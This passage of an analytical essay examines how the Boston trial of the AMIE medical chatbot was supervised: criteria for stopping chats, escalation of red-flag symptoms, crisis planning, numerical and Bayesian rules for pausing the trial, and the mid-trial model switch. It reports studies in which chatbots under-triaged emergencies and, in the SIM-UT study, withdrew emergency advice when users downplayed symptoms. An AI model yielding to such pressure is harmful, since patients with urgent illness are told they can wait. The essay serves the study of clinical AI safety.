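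A planned debrief changes the result, because the patient is unlikely to take the tablets together during the chat and the supervisor will speak to her as soon as it ends. If the debrief would prevent 90% of the harm, stopping early averts only the remaining 4 points. The expected benefit of stopping falls to 0.4 points, so the supervisor should let the chat continue. The chance of harm would have to exceed 50% to justify stopping.

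Suppose the patient is having a stroke and AMIE has advised rest. A correction at the end of the chat may come too late. If the debrief would prevent none of the harm, the threshold stays at 5%. The table keeps the other numbers the same to isolate the effect of the debrief.

| Invented situation | Chance of harm (*p*) | Harm averted by stopping (*H*) | *p* × *H* | Cost of stopping (*C*) | Stop if *p* exceeds | Decision |
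|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine error, no debrief | 10% | 40 | 4 | 2 | 5% | Stop |
| Medicine error, debrief planned | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 50% | Continue |
| Stroke, debrief planned | 10% | 40 | 4 | 2 | 5% | Stop |

A stroke would do far more harm than a typical medication error. If that harm were scored at 1,000 points, a chance of it above 0.2% would justify stopping the conversation.

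The calculation holds only if the debrief works. The supervisor has to remember the error at the end of a long chat, and the patient has to stay on the call and believe the correction. A debrief also comes too late to spare the patient a fright or to keep a false statement by AMIE from affecting the patient's answers. In such cases a quick remark during the chat may be better than waiting, and it disrupts the chat less than stopping it.

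Stopping a conversation did little harm to patients in Boston, because they already had an appointment and a physician was on the call. It was a bigger problem for the researchers, who needed 100 full conversations and were recruiting slowly. The study's needs should not affect the decision about a patient, although a supervisor who was also an author of the study might have felt pressure to let a conversation continue. There is no evidence that this affected anyone's judgement.

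A debrief after every chat should also make stops rarer, even if the agent makes just as many correctable errors. This is another reason not to compare the Boston count directly with one from a trial without debriefs.

### Four invented cases

In a hypothetical case, a man tells AMIE that surgeons replaced his knee three weeks ago, and AMIE replies as though the operation were three weeks away. If he has come about a rash on his arm, the supervisor can correct the date in the debrief, much as a Boston supervisor corrected a real mistake of this kind with a remark. If he has come about a swollen calf, the date matters because recent knee surgery raises the risk of a blood clot. The supervisor should speak up at once and ask him to type the right date so that AMIE can take it into account. Stopping the conversation would make sense if AMIE then dismissed the swelling, or if the man mentioned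 being short of breath.

Another patient, a woman of 60, has had months of constipation and has lost weight without trying. AMIE includes bowel cancer in its list of possibilities to discuss with her PCP. This is frightening but reasonable, and leaving it out would be worse, so the clinical-harm criterion does not apply. If she is shaken but keeps asking questions, the supervisor can let AMIE answer them and then return to the subject in the debrief. If she panics, the distress criterion applies even though AMIE has made no mistake. Stopping would let a physician talk to her sooner, which is probably what she needs, but someone who saw only the total number of stops might think AMIE had made an error. In the real Boston case, AMIE listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious, but the supervisor did not stop the chat.

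False reassurance can look much less alarming. A 55-year-old man writes that his chest used to feel tight on the stairs, but since this morning it has felt tight even when he is sitting down. AMIE suggests heartburn and advises him to mention it at his visit on Thursday. He thanks AMIE, shows no distress and does not ask to stop, so only the clinical-harm criterion applies, but it clearly does. New chest tightness at rest can be a sign of a heart attack, so the supervisor should stop the chat and begin the emergency plan. If AMIE had instead wrongly reassured him about a mole that had been changing for months, the correction could wait for the debrief.

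The last patient is seeking help for headaches. When AMIE asks about her family's health, she types that her father died of a brain tumour and that she is crying. The question was appropriate, and her distress is about the illness. A supervisor who reads the distress criterion strictly would let the chat continue. Another might stop it because AMIE's question brought on the tears. A third might step in and ask whether she wants to continue, and if she said no, could record the stop as the patient's request. The same moment could therefore be recorded as no stop, a stop for distress or a withdrawal. Asking her seems kindest, even though it makes the count harder to interpret.

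## Red-flag symptoms and escalation to emergency care

A supervisor has less time to think about a possible medical emergency than about any other reason to interrupt a chat. The sign is usually a red-flag symptom, one that may indicate a condition needing urgent care. Many people with a red-flag symptom have nothing dangerous, but they need a prompt examination to find out.

Common symptoms such as headache and dizziness become red flags because of how they began or what came with them. Dizziness is usually harmless, but dizziness with weakness down one side of the body can be a sign of a stroke. A child with an ear infection who gets a bad headache and can't bear bright light may have meningitis. A sudden, severe headache in a healthy 20-year-old may come from bleeding around the brain. An agent has to ask about both the onset and the accompanying symptoms, and weigh the answers together.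 *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle patients' requests, reports that agents often judged symptoms one at a time, which can miss a serious illness that appears as several mild complaints. They were most likely to skip the screening questions when the patient wanted something routine, such as a prescription refill.

### Five chances to catch a red flag

In Boston, a red flag could come to light at five points between the booking and the visit.

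| Point in the chain | Information available | Wait if the red flag goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic triage | The complaint the patient gave when booking | Until the chat |
| AMIE's questions and advice | What the patient types, with no health record, examination or tone of voice | Moments, if the supervisor notices; otherwise until the debrief |
| Live supervisor | The same conversation, read by a physician | Until the debrief at the end of the chat |
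| Debrief | The patient's spoken answers to a physician's questions | Up to five days, until the visit |
| PCP visit | An examination, the patient's chart, tests and, if the PCP has read it, the transcript | No fixed limit, because the patient has to come back or get worse |

AMIE seems to have been good at asking about symptoms. The physicians who rated the transcripts gave it the top mark for its systems review, which covers symptoms elsewhere in the body, in 96 of 98 conversations. They rated its questions about patients' backgrounds lower, though low marks were still rare. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters accepted AMIE's omission of family history in 43 conversations. That omission is reasonable for a sore throat, but a parent's early heart attack would matter a good deal in someone with chest pain.

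The longest delay comes after the debrief, when a patient who has hung up with an unnoticed red flag may not speak to another clinician for five days. The supervisor can reduce this risk by telling every patient which changes mean they should seek emergency care without waiting for the appointment, as one supervisor did in Boston. This takes a minute and works even if the supervisor has misjudged the case, provided the patient remembers the advice.

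Having five checks also protects patients less than one might expect, because AMIE, the supervisor and the debrief all depend on what the patient tells them. If each missed one red flag in five and their misses were independent, only 0.8% of red flags (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would get past all three. But if one patient in ten with a red flag never mentions it and nobody draws it out, the share that gets through rises to almost 11%. Watching more carefully would hardly reduce that figure, but asking better questions might, by getting more patients to mention their symptoms.

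### A patient booked for heartburn

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has booked a clinic visit for heartburn and chats with AMIE four days beforehand. She had told the clinic's staff about burning after meals, and they reasonably decided it was not an emergency. Halfway through the chat, she types that she also gets pressure in her chest when she carries shopping upstairs, and that it goes away when she rests. This is the classic pattern of angina, in which narrowed arteries leave the heart muscle short of blood. People often mistake it for indigestion.

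AMIE should stop asking about food and find out how urgent her symptoms are. It should ask whether she has the pressure now, when it started, whether it now comes more often or with less effort, and whether she has been breathless or sweaty or had pain in her arm or jaw. If the pressure is there now, has come on at rest, or is new or getting worse, AMIE should tell her to call 911. If it has followed the same pattern for months and she feels well, a clinician should still speak to her that day. AMIE normally gives its assessment in the fourth of its five phases, but it must give this advice before then.

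The advice should also be a single instruction at the top of the message. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, shows how easily it can get lost among other text. When a user typed only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 began with self-care tips, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911 and a set of possible causes. It put the questions it needed to ask at the end, where a dizzy user might not reach them.

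The supervisor should turn the microphone on and ask the same questions aloud. If the woman is feeling the pressure at that moment, the supervisor should not wait for AMIE's reply. This protects her, but nobody learns whether AMIE would have sent her to hospital. The researchers can recover some of that evidence later by giving the same model the conversation up to and including her message and reading its reply. They should do this several times, since the replies will vary.

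If the patient's answers point to an emergency, the supervisor ends the chat and stays on the call until help arrives. A second staff member should phone the clinic and the PCP at once, because the usual emailed transcript might not be read in time. Later, someone should check that the patient reached the hospital, deal with the booked appointment, and file any report the review board requires.

The trial's record of the event should include:

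- the time of her message about chest pressure, and AMIE's next message word for word
- when the supervisor spoke, and whether AMIE had already given the right advice
- where she went, when she got there and what the diagnosis was

The note on AMIE's advice matters because the trial would count a safety stop here even if AMIE had correctly told her to call 911.

### Why the Boston trial leaves escalation untested

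Nobody in the Boston trial went to emergency care as a result of it. That is what one would expect, since clinic staff had already sent the evident emergencies elsewhere, but it means the trial cannot show how well AMIE recognises an emergency. The usual measure is sensitivity:

sensitivity = emergencies that the agent escalates / all emergencies among its patients

This rate is undefined because its denominator, the number of known emergencies, is zero. An agent that told every patient to wait for the appointment would have produced the same result.

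Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle such a case in the real world "remains unstudied". They reply that AMIE "has been trained to suggest immediate action", such as a visit to the emergency room, and cite two earlier papers on AMIE. This is evidence of what the developers intended, supported by simulated consultations, but it doesn't show how often AMIE would recognise an emergency that a patient describes badly. The word "trained" is puzzling because Google had not trained the Boston version's model further for medicine. It may refer to an earlier version of AMIE or to written instructions.

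One result from the trial bears on the heartburn case. The researchers tracked AMIE's list of possible diagnoses from turn to turn. When the final list included the right diagnosis, the list had been much better from the first turn than in other conversations, and it improved as the conversation went on. In the other conversations, further questions did not improve the list, yet AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount. So when AMIE starts with a poor list, a late clue may not correct it, and AMIE's growing confidence does not reveal the error.

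A larger trial of the same design would be a slow way to measure sensitivity. If one screened patient in 200 had an emergency (a figure invented for illustration), researchers would need about 6,000 conversations to see 30 emergencies. That is more than four times the number of urgent visits the clinic had in the eight months. Testing the agent in the waiting area of an emergency department would probably be better, because nurses there have already assessed everyone and no patient's care depends on the chatbot. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician who works on patient safety, calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for such systems and says human clinicians still do it better.

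### Tests of chatbots' emergency advice in 2026

Until somebody runs such a trial, the evidence comes from studies of other chatbots, mostly using written cases. Two studies in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 drew the most attention, including a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. According to the AAFP, the chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and gave overly urgent advice in 65% of the non-urgent cases.

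Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and found that the 52% came from only four cases with two diagnoses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health fell short in 33 of its 64 responses to these cases, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. A physician who audited some of the new answers did not agree that the asthma cases had to go straight to the emergency department.

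Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, which made the models choose one of four letters, 17% of responses to the four emergency cases under-triaged the patient. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer those same rewritten messages with a letter. All the free-text "misses" advised care within a day or two, and typically told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high.

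The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use. I don't find the free-text answers very reassuring, though, because they leave the final decision to the patient.

 Whether patients make that decision well was the subject of the other *Nature Medicine* study.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5%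 of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, which was better at naming serious conditions.

Much of the trouble came from users' incomplete messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message left out important facts. Users supplied more later in only seven of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

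The models Bean and colleagues tested date from 2024. Current models know more medicine, but that does not help when a patient never mentions a symptom. AMIE's persistent questioning might bring it out, which is a good argument for an agent that takes a history over one that waits for questions. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI-simulated patients, who did better than the real people and whose results only weakly predicted theirs. This is a reason to be cautious about the developers' tests of AMIE on simulated patients, and about most of the newer studies.

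The study closest to the heartburn case is *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models on conversations between a nurse and an emergency patient, shown a piece at a time, with an urgency rating required at each stage. The ratings depended almost entirely on the first four utterances, which contained the main complaint, and removing later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. On 50 of the conversations, three clinicians scored about 0.9 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more heavily, while the best model scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could identify the red flags in later messages when asked, but had difficulty changing their ratings to match. A model with this problem might list exertional chest pressure in its summary and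 still treat the woman as a heartburn patient.

An agent may also recognise an emergency and then withdraw its warning. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed off when simulated users played down their symptoms. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. The first two authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method, so they have an interest in finding such faults. Still, the examples suggest that an agent should lower its estimate of urgency only when the patient gives it a new fact, not a guess such as "It's probably just my reflux".

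Making an agent more cautious can lead it to send more people to urgent care unnecessarily. In CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 messages, 51 of which called for urgent care. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend it in 15.7% of the urgent cases, and a short instruction to be safe and clear about the next step cut this to 9.8%. But with that instruction, it recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the cases that did not need it. If those rates held for 1,000 patients of whom five had an emergency, GPT-5.5 would recommend urgent care to four or five of those five and to about 164 people who did not need it. A clinic could not sustain that many unnecessary referrals. Asking another question first would often be better, but even with the instruction, the 11 models did so in only a third of the cases where it was the right step.

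*ELICITED* (2026), another test of triage through conversation, reports that the newer models GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer large under-triage errors than several models with freely downloadable weights. It also reports that they stated lower confidence when they badly underestimated a case. If that holds with real patients, an agent could call a clinician whenever its confidence drops.

### Why self-harm needs a separate plan

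A clear instruction to call 911 may be enough for a patient with chest pressure, who usually wants help. A patient thinking of suicide may not want anyone to step in and can close the laptop at any moment. Stopping the chat with that patient is safe only if a physician takes over immediately, because otherwise the patient loses their only contact.

Before the first message, staff need the patient's current location, a phone number in case the video call drops and, if the patient agrees, the name of someone nearby. They should confirm the location because the address in the chart may be wrong for that day. One Boston patient was in another state when her remote visit was due. A supervisor who dials 911 will normally reach emergency services in the supervisor's own area, which may be far from the patient. Chatbots can make worse mistakes. In Bean and colleagues' study, one gave a participant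 in Britain part of an American phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency line.

The crisis plan should settle who keeps talking to the patient, who calls for help, which clinician takes over and when staff may send help without the patient's consent. It is too late to decide these things once a patient has typed that they have taken pills. Before patients agree to take part, they should know when staff may send help without their consent. Even a trial that excludes mental-health complaints needs such a plan, because one came up during a chat in Boston despite that exclusion. Brodeur and colleagues do not describe the steps of the safety plans that the Boston supervisors learned. Staff for Therabot, a chatbot built for mental-health treatment, contacted users when a safety concern arose.

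Psychiatric crises are also difficult to recognise. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbots written cases, each with all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) and reported high confidence each time. They often noticed that the person was deteriorating badly but advised care within a day or two because the message mentioned no active suicidal intent or violence. In the ChatGPT Health test, suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

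When Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the same psychiatric cases, pairs of clinicians chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time. A crisis plan should therefore not require the supervisor to feel sure that a case is urgent before acting. Even when a message only hints at suicide, the supervisor should join the call and ask about it directly.

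## Pausing or ending a whole trial

A fault in AMIE could affect many patients, so the Boston researchers also needed a way to halt the whole trial. They planned one safety pause, after the first ten patients.

### The ten-patient pilot

In the pilot that Brodeur and colleagues describe, the ten patients had their clinic visits with five attending physicians. Hospital staff working on the study then reviewed the transcripts and other data, and the trial resumed with the protocol unchanged.

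Reading the transcripts was a good way to check the supervisors because it could reveal dangerous messages they had let pass. Counting stops can't do this, since a supervisor who misses every dangerous message records no stops. But Brodeur and colleagues do not describe what the staff found or what finding would have kept the trial closed.

The paper does not give the length of the pause either. If it lasted only a week or two, the trial restarted well before the eight-week chart reviews, so the staff could not yet know whether AMIE had left a serious illness off any of the ten lists.

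The pilot was also easier than what followed because it used only attendings. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat in the study, 38 were due to see a resident or a nurse practitioner. The pilot therefore could not have revealed any problem with sending the transcript to a resident instead of the supervising attending.

### What the hospital approved and the researchers registered

The hospital's ethics committee, the Committee on Clinical Investigations, approved the protocol, and every patient gave written consent. American ethics committees can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm, so someone outside the research team could have stopped the trial. However, these committees mostly rely on what researchers report to them.

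The researchers submitted their plan to the public trial registry on 9 March 2025, and the first patient joined on 2 April. Registering outcomes in advance makes it harder to pick the favorable ones later. A copy of the record at Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists eight primary outcomes, the first of which is the number and type of chat terminations. The longer description in the Beth Israel Lahey Health entry instead calls recruitment the primary endpoint, which is common for a pilot study but does not measure safety.

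Neither version of the record mentions the ten-patient pilot, the pause, or a threshold number of stops for halting the trial. Brodeur and colleagues call the pause prespecified, so it was presumably in the protocol that the ethics committee approved. They report no numerical stopping boundary or independent data monitoring board.

A data monitoring board reviews a trial's results while they are still coming in. The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), makes such a board optional. The board advises the sponsor "whether to continue, modify or stop a trial", according to the definition quoted in *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a page from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP). The sponsor makes the decision.

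The Boston study's own staff did the reviewing. Brodeur and colleagues thank several people outside the author list for helping to design a safe protocol and build the safety infrastructure, but that is different from reviewing results as they arrive. A full board would probably have been excessive for 100 patients who each had a physician on the call. One physician with no stake in the study could have read the ten pilot transcripts with little effort.

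### What ten clean conversations can exclude

The pilot's ten conversations produced no safety stops. If a share *p* of conversations warrant a stop, supervisors notice every such conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of no stops in ten is (1 − *p*)^10. If the true rate were 10%, that chance would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

| True share of chats that warrant a stop | Chance that ten in a row are clean |
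|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 26% | 5% |

By the usual 5% standard, ten conversations without a safety stop rule out only rates of dangerous conversations above about 26%. A pilot of this size can catch an agent that is dangerous in one chat in three, but an agent that is dangerous in one chat in twenty would pass more often than not. If supervisors noticed only half of the chats that warranted a stop, the test would be weaker still, and an agent with a true rate of 10% would pass as easily as one with a rate of 5% under supervisors who missed nothing.

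Reading the transcripts can reveal more than counting the stops, because minor faults are usually more common than dangerous ones. A fault that occurs in 30% of chats has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten. The Boston pause was therefore a reasonable way to find frequent faults before another 90 patients encountered them, though it could not show that dangerous faults were rare.

### A numerical rule for pausing

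A numerical stopping rule sets in advance how many bad events, among how many patients, will halt recruitment. Suppose researchers decide to pause at the second safety stop within 20 conversations. Suppose also that they can accept an agent that warrants a stop in 2% of conversations while a physician is watching, but not one that warrants a stop in 10%.

The trial continues only if the 20 conversations produce no stops or exactly one, so:

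chance of pausing = 1 − (1 − *p*)^20 − 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^19

If the true stop rate is 2%, the chance of no stops in the first 20 conversations is 66.8% and the chance of exactly one is 27.2%. That leaves a 6% chance of two or more stops, which would pause the trial. Such a pause would be a false alarm because the agent is acceptable. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of no stops is 12.2% and the chance of exactly one is 27.0%, so the chance of pausing is 61%. The rule would therefore fail to pause the trial of the worse agent about four times in ten.

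| Researchers pause at | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 2% (false alarm) | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First stop within 20 conversations | 33% | 88% |
| Second stop within 20 | 6% | 61% |
| Third stop within 20 | 1% | 32% |
| Fifth stop within 100 | 5% | 98% |

With 20 conversations, researchers can reduce false alarms only by missing more bad agents. Waiting for more conversations reduces both errors, but more patients then talk to the agent before anyone acts. If each conversation has a 10% chance of being stopped, the second stop comes at about the 20th conversation on average and the fifth at about the 50th.

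The number of stops that triggers a pause also has to rise as the trial grows. If researchers still paused at the second stop over 100 conversations, an acceptable agent would set off a false alarm 60% of the time. They could instead pause at the second stop within the first 20 conversations or the fifth within the first 100, which catches some bad agents early and most of the rest later. The combined false alarm rate is about 10%, higher than for either rule alone, because an acceptable agent can trigger either rule by chance.

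The number of false alarms a trial should accept depends on how disruptive a pause would be. Halting a drug trial may interrupt treatment that patients need. In the Boston trial, patients had their clinic appointments whether or not they chatted with AMIE, so a pause would have delayed the research but had very little effect on patients. This is a good argument for a strict rule in a first trial, perhaps even a pause after the first safety stop.

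The count should leave out patients who ask to end the chat for reasons unrelated to the agent. It also shouldn't be the only rule, because one serious injury is enough reason to pause, however many conversations without harm came before it. Ending the trial should require a stricter test than pausing it. For example, the trial could end if the same dangerous fault returns after the researchers believed they had fixed it.

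Larger trials often schedule a formal analysis of the results partway through. MedPath, a database of clinical trials, lists a planned trial of AI advice for about 1,000 intensive-care patients, with medical errors as the main outcome. The researchers plan an interim analysis at 12 months to assess "feasibility, integrity, and futility", where futility means that the trial no longer has a realistic chance of answering its question. A single analysis at 12 months would be far too late to protect the early patients from a faulty agent, so a trial like this needs another safeguard until then.

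No numerical rule would have halted the Boston trial, since there were no safety stops to count. But if there had been a second stop, the researchers, who were already recruiting slowly, would have had a strong incentive to attribute it to bad luck. A threshold set in advance would have made that harder.

### How a Bayesian rule differs

The rule above depends on how often a given agent would set off a pause. A Bayesian rule instead uses the probability that the agent's true rate is too high, given the results so far. Researchers start with a prior, meaning their beliefs about that rate before the first patient, and update it after each conversation.

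Suppose they decide that a rate above 5% is too high and that they will pause when the probability of such a rate passes 80%. Their prior carries the same weight as having seen 20 earlier conversations with one stop. (Formally it is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. Each stop adds 1 to the first parameter and each clean conversation adds 1 to the second.)

| Results so far | Probability that the true rate is above 5% | Decision |
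|---|---|---|
| No conversations yet | 38% | Start |
| 10 conversations, no stops | 23% | Continue |
| 5 conversations, 2 stops | 88% | Pause |
| 20 conversations, 2 stops | 69% | Continue |
| 20 conversations, 3 stops | 87% | Pause |

The fixed rule pauses the trial after two stops, whether they occur in five conversations or in twenty. The Bayesian rule pauses it only in the first case, because fifteen more conversations without a stop are evidence in the agent's favor. Researchers can also apply the Bayesian rule after any conversation, without fixing a block of 20. Frequent checking still produces false alarms, so they should simulate the rule before the trial to see how often it would halt an acceptable agent.

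The main weakness of this rule is that it depends on the choice of prior. A more pessimistic researcher might start from a prior equivalent to having seen one stop in ten conversations. After ten conversations without a stop, that researcher would still see a 38% probability that the rate is above 5%, the same probability the first researcher started with. A developer with strong confidence in its own simulations could choose a prior so favorable that several stops would hardly change it. Someone without a stake in the agent should choose the prior, or the researchers should show that the rule gives similar answers under a pessimistic one.

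### Changing the model halfway

Both kinds of rule are based on the assumption that the agent stays the same, but in Boston the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. Brodeur and colleagues report no second pilot or second pause, and they do not give separate results for the two models.

There is a strong case for pausing again after such a model switch. The pilot staff had read only conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a different model can behave differently under the same written instructions. Flash might ask fewer follow-up questions or give up more easily on a vague answer. Researchers testing a drug would not swap the compound halfway and assume that the early safety results still held. Supervisors may also have relaxed after 50 conversations in which AMIE rarely went wrong. A week's pause for review would have delayed only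 about three patients, since the trial averaged about three conversations a week.

There were also reasons to change models without pausing the trial. Slow replies were a problem for patients as well as researchers, since someone waiting for an answer may think the system has failed. The two models belong to the same family, and every patient still had a physician on the call and a debrief afterwards. Another ten conversations would have been enough to detect only a large decline (see the first table). If every change required a pause, researchers might also delay useful repairs, including safety fixes.

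Testing Flash before the switch would probably have been better than pausing the trial afterwards. Without putting any patient at risk, the researchers could have given Flash the conversations they already had, cut off just before one of AMIE's replies, and asked physicians to compare Flash's reply with the original. They could have included messages describing red-flag symptoms, which were scarce among the real patients. Hospital staff could then have read the first ten Flash transcripts as they came in, and paused recruitment only if they found something worrying. This much checking is reasonable for a change that can alter what patients read, though it would be excessive for a change of server.

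The lack of stops under either model does not show that the two were equally safe. If Flash had warranted a stop in 3% of chats, there would still have been a 22% chance of no stops in 50 chats. The physicians' ratings and the accuracy of AMIE's lists would be more informative because every conversation has them. Brodeur and colleagues could publish these by model from the data they already hold, although the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

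Any running count should also restart after a switch, because the old model's good record could make the new one look safer than it is. Suppose the researchers had used the Bayesian rule above and Flash had caused two stops in its first five conversations. With a fresh count, the probability of a rate above 5% would be 88%, and they would pause. If they carried over the 50 clean conversations with Pro, it would be only 28%, and they would continue.

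### What current guidance asks for

Three checklists for clinical studies of AI list what researchers should document but leave them to decide when to stop a study. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which is the plan written before a trial. CONSORT-AI covers the report of a finished trial, and DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in real care.

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to a general checklist for trial protocols. One item is a statement of which version of the algorithm researchers will use. The Boston registry entry lists only AMIE, with no model or version, so readers would not learn of the switch from it.

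SPIRIT-AI also calls for an analysis of performance errors, which Cruz Rivera and colleagues define as instances where the AI "fails to perform as expected". Researchers specify what counts as an error, and can include a failure to produce any output. The five system failures in Boston could therefore be performance errors, as could AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation, even though none of them was a safety stop. A protocol that defined such errors in advance could have had supervisors record every one, giving the staff much more to review during the pause.

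The CONSORT-AI text, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, asks for the algorithm version and the protocol for acting on the AI's recommendations. It calls its items minimum requirements and notes that journal editors often found such details missing. A guide to both checklists, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, adds that authors must state whether the version changed during the trial. Brodeur and colleagues reported their change, naming both models and when they switched.

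DECIDE-AI fits the Boston trial best because it is meant for early studies. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, reports that Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and that safety is one of its four main concerns. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, suggests including the key safety endpoints even in a study's abstract. The Boston abstract reports that there were no stops but leaves out the supervisors' remarks to patients.

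Under DECIDE-AI, researchers who change the system during a study should also report when and why they did so, and whether outcomes changed afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues report the timing and the reason, but not whether outcomes changed. They followed a different checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, which is for studies that develop or test language models.

Unlike the checklists, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) covers how researchers run a trial as well as how they describe it. It has sections on suspending a trial or ending it early, and on reporting safety problems. Its main part took effect in the European Union in July 2025, while the Boston trial was under way, and an annex follows in January 2027. Under the guideline, oversight should be in proportion to the risk, which supports putting more effort into live supervision than into a large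 monitoring board.

The guideline's stated scope, however, is interventional trials of medicines, vaccines and other biological products. AMIE is software, and the registry lists the Boston trial as observational, even though researchers gave patients a new chatbot. Researchers testing an agent can still follow the guideline voluntarily. Neither the guideline nor the three checklists specify how many stops should trigger a pause in a trial, so researchers have to choose that number themselves.

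## What the supervisors did and what zero stops can show

Brodeur and colleagues report that the seven supervisors in Boston made no safety stops, under any of the four criteria, in the 100 chats that patients completed. This is a good result for a first trial with real patients, and an agent that was often dangerous would almost certainly have triggered at least one stop. But supervisors did speak up a few times, and we can learn more about AMIE from those occasions than from the absence of stops.

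### Three remarks or six

The preprint describes three supervisor remarks. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected a date because AMIE had written that a patient's operation was still to come when it had already happened. Supervisors made these remarks "during or at the conclusion of" the chats, but the preprint does not specify the timing of each one.

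The *Lancet* version seems to report more conversations that supervisors corrected or added to than the preprint does. According to Hits Radio, AMIE hallucinated in one conversation, and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News also mentions one made-up statement, and says physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. The two accounts agree if the hallucination and the five additions occurred in six separate chats. If the hallucination occurred in a chat where the supervisor also added something, the total would be five. Six is the more cautious figure, and it is twice the preprint's.

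The preprint's three remarks are probably among the six. If so, the surgery date is the hallucination, the two clarifications are additions, and the preprint omits three other additions. The researchers may have later counted small points from the debriefs, or a peer reviewer may have asked for a broader definition. Hits Radio does not describe the additions, so readers can't tell from its report whether they were trivial.

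The short blog post *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) describes "minor hallucinations" and frequent additions. It probably overstates the problem, since there were only five additions in 100 chats and both news reports mention only one hallucination.

### The PCPs' ratings of harm

The PCPs rated harm separately, after seeing the patient. Of the 60 surveys they returned, 44 came from PCPs who had looked at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Brodeur and colleagues report the ratings as percentages, which work out to 25 "harmless", five "somewhat harmless", 13 neutral, one "somewhat harmful" and none "very harmful".

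The "somewhat harmful" rating went to the chat in which AMIE listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. No supervisor stopped that chat, so the count of stops does not include the one harm a PCP recorded. The supervisor may have judged the patient's distress too mild to justify stopping. The distress may also have grown after the call ended, when the supervisor could no longer see it.

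One in 44 is about 2%, but with so few surveys the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 12%. The surveys also cover fewer than half of the 98 visits. The question was about preparing for the appointment with AMIE's output, so a PCP thinking about preparation might have overlooked a patient's sleepless night. The 13 neutral ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Which conversations belong in the total

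A safety stop ends a chat early, so a stopped chat would not normally count as completed. The researchers recruited until they had 100 completed chats, so those 100 would have included no stops even if supervisors had stopped ten others. The zero is informative only because the researchers also account for the 14 chats that began but did not finish, and list none of them as a safety stop. It is therefore fairer to report zero stops in the 114 chats that began, although some of the 14 may have ended too early to reveal much.

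Two of those 14 patients raised subjects that the protocol excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. The researchers recorded both as exclusions. This is reasonable for counting AMIE's mistakes, since a patient can bring up a pregnancy without AMIE doing anything wrong. But both chats should count as interventions when judging whether a clinic could remove the supervisor, because the trial's rules did not allow AMIE to finish either of them.

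The emergency question is also a borderline case. Supervisors were told to interrupt a chat if they identified potential for clinical harm, and a supervisor who asks questions to rule out an emergency has surely identified that potential. On a strict reading of the criterion, this would be a safety stop if the supervisor asked while the chat was still running, but not if the chat had already ended.

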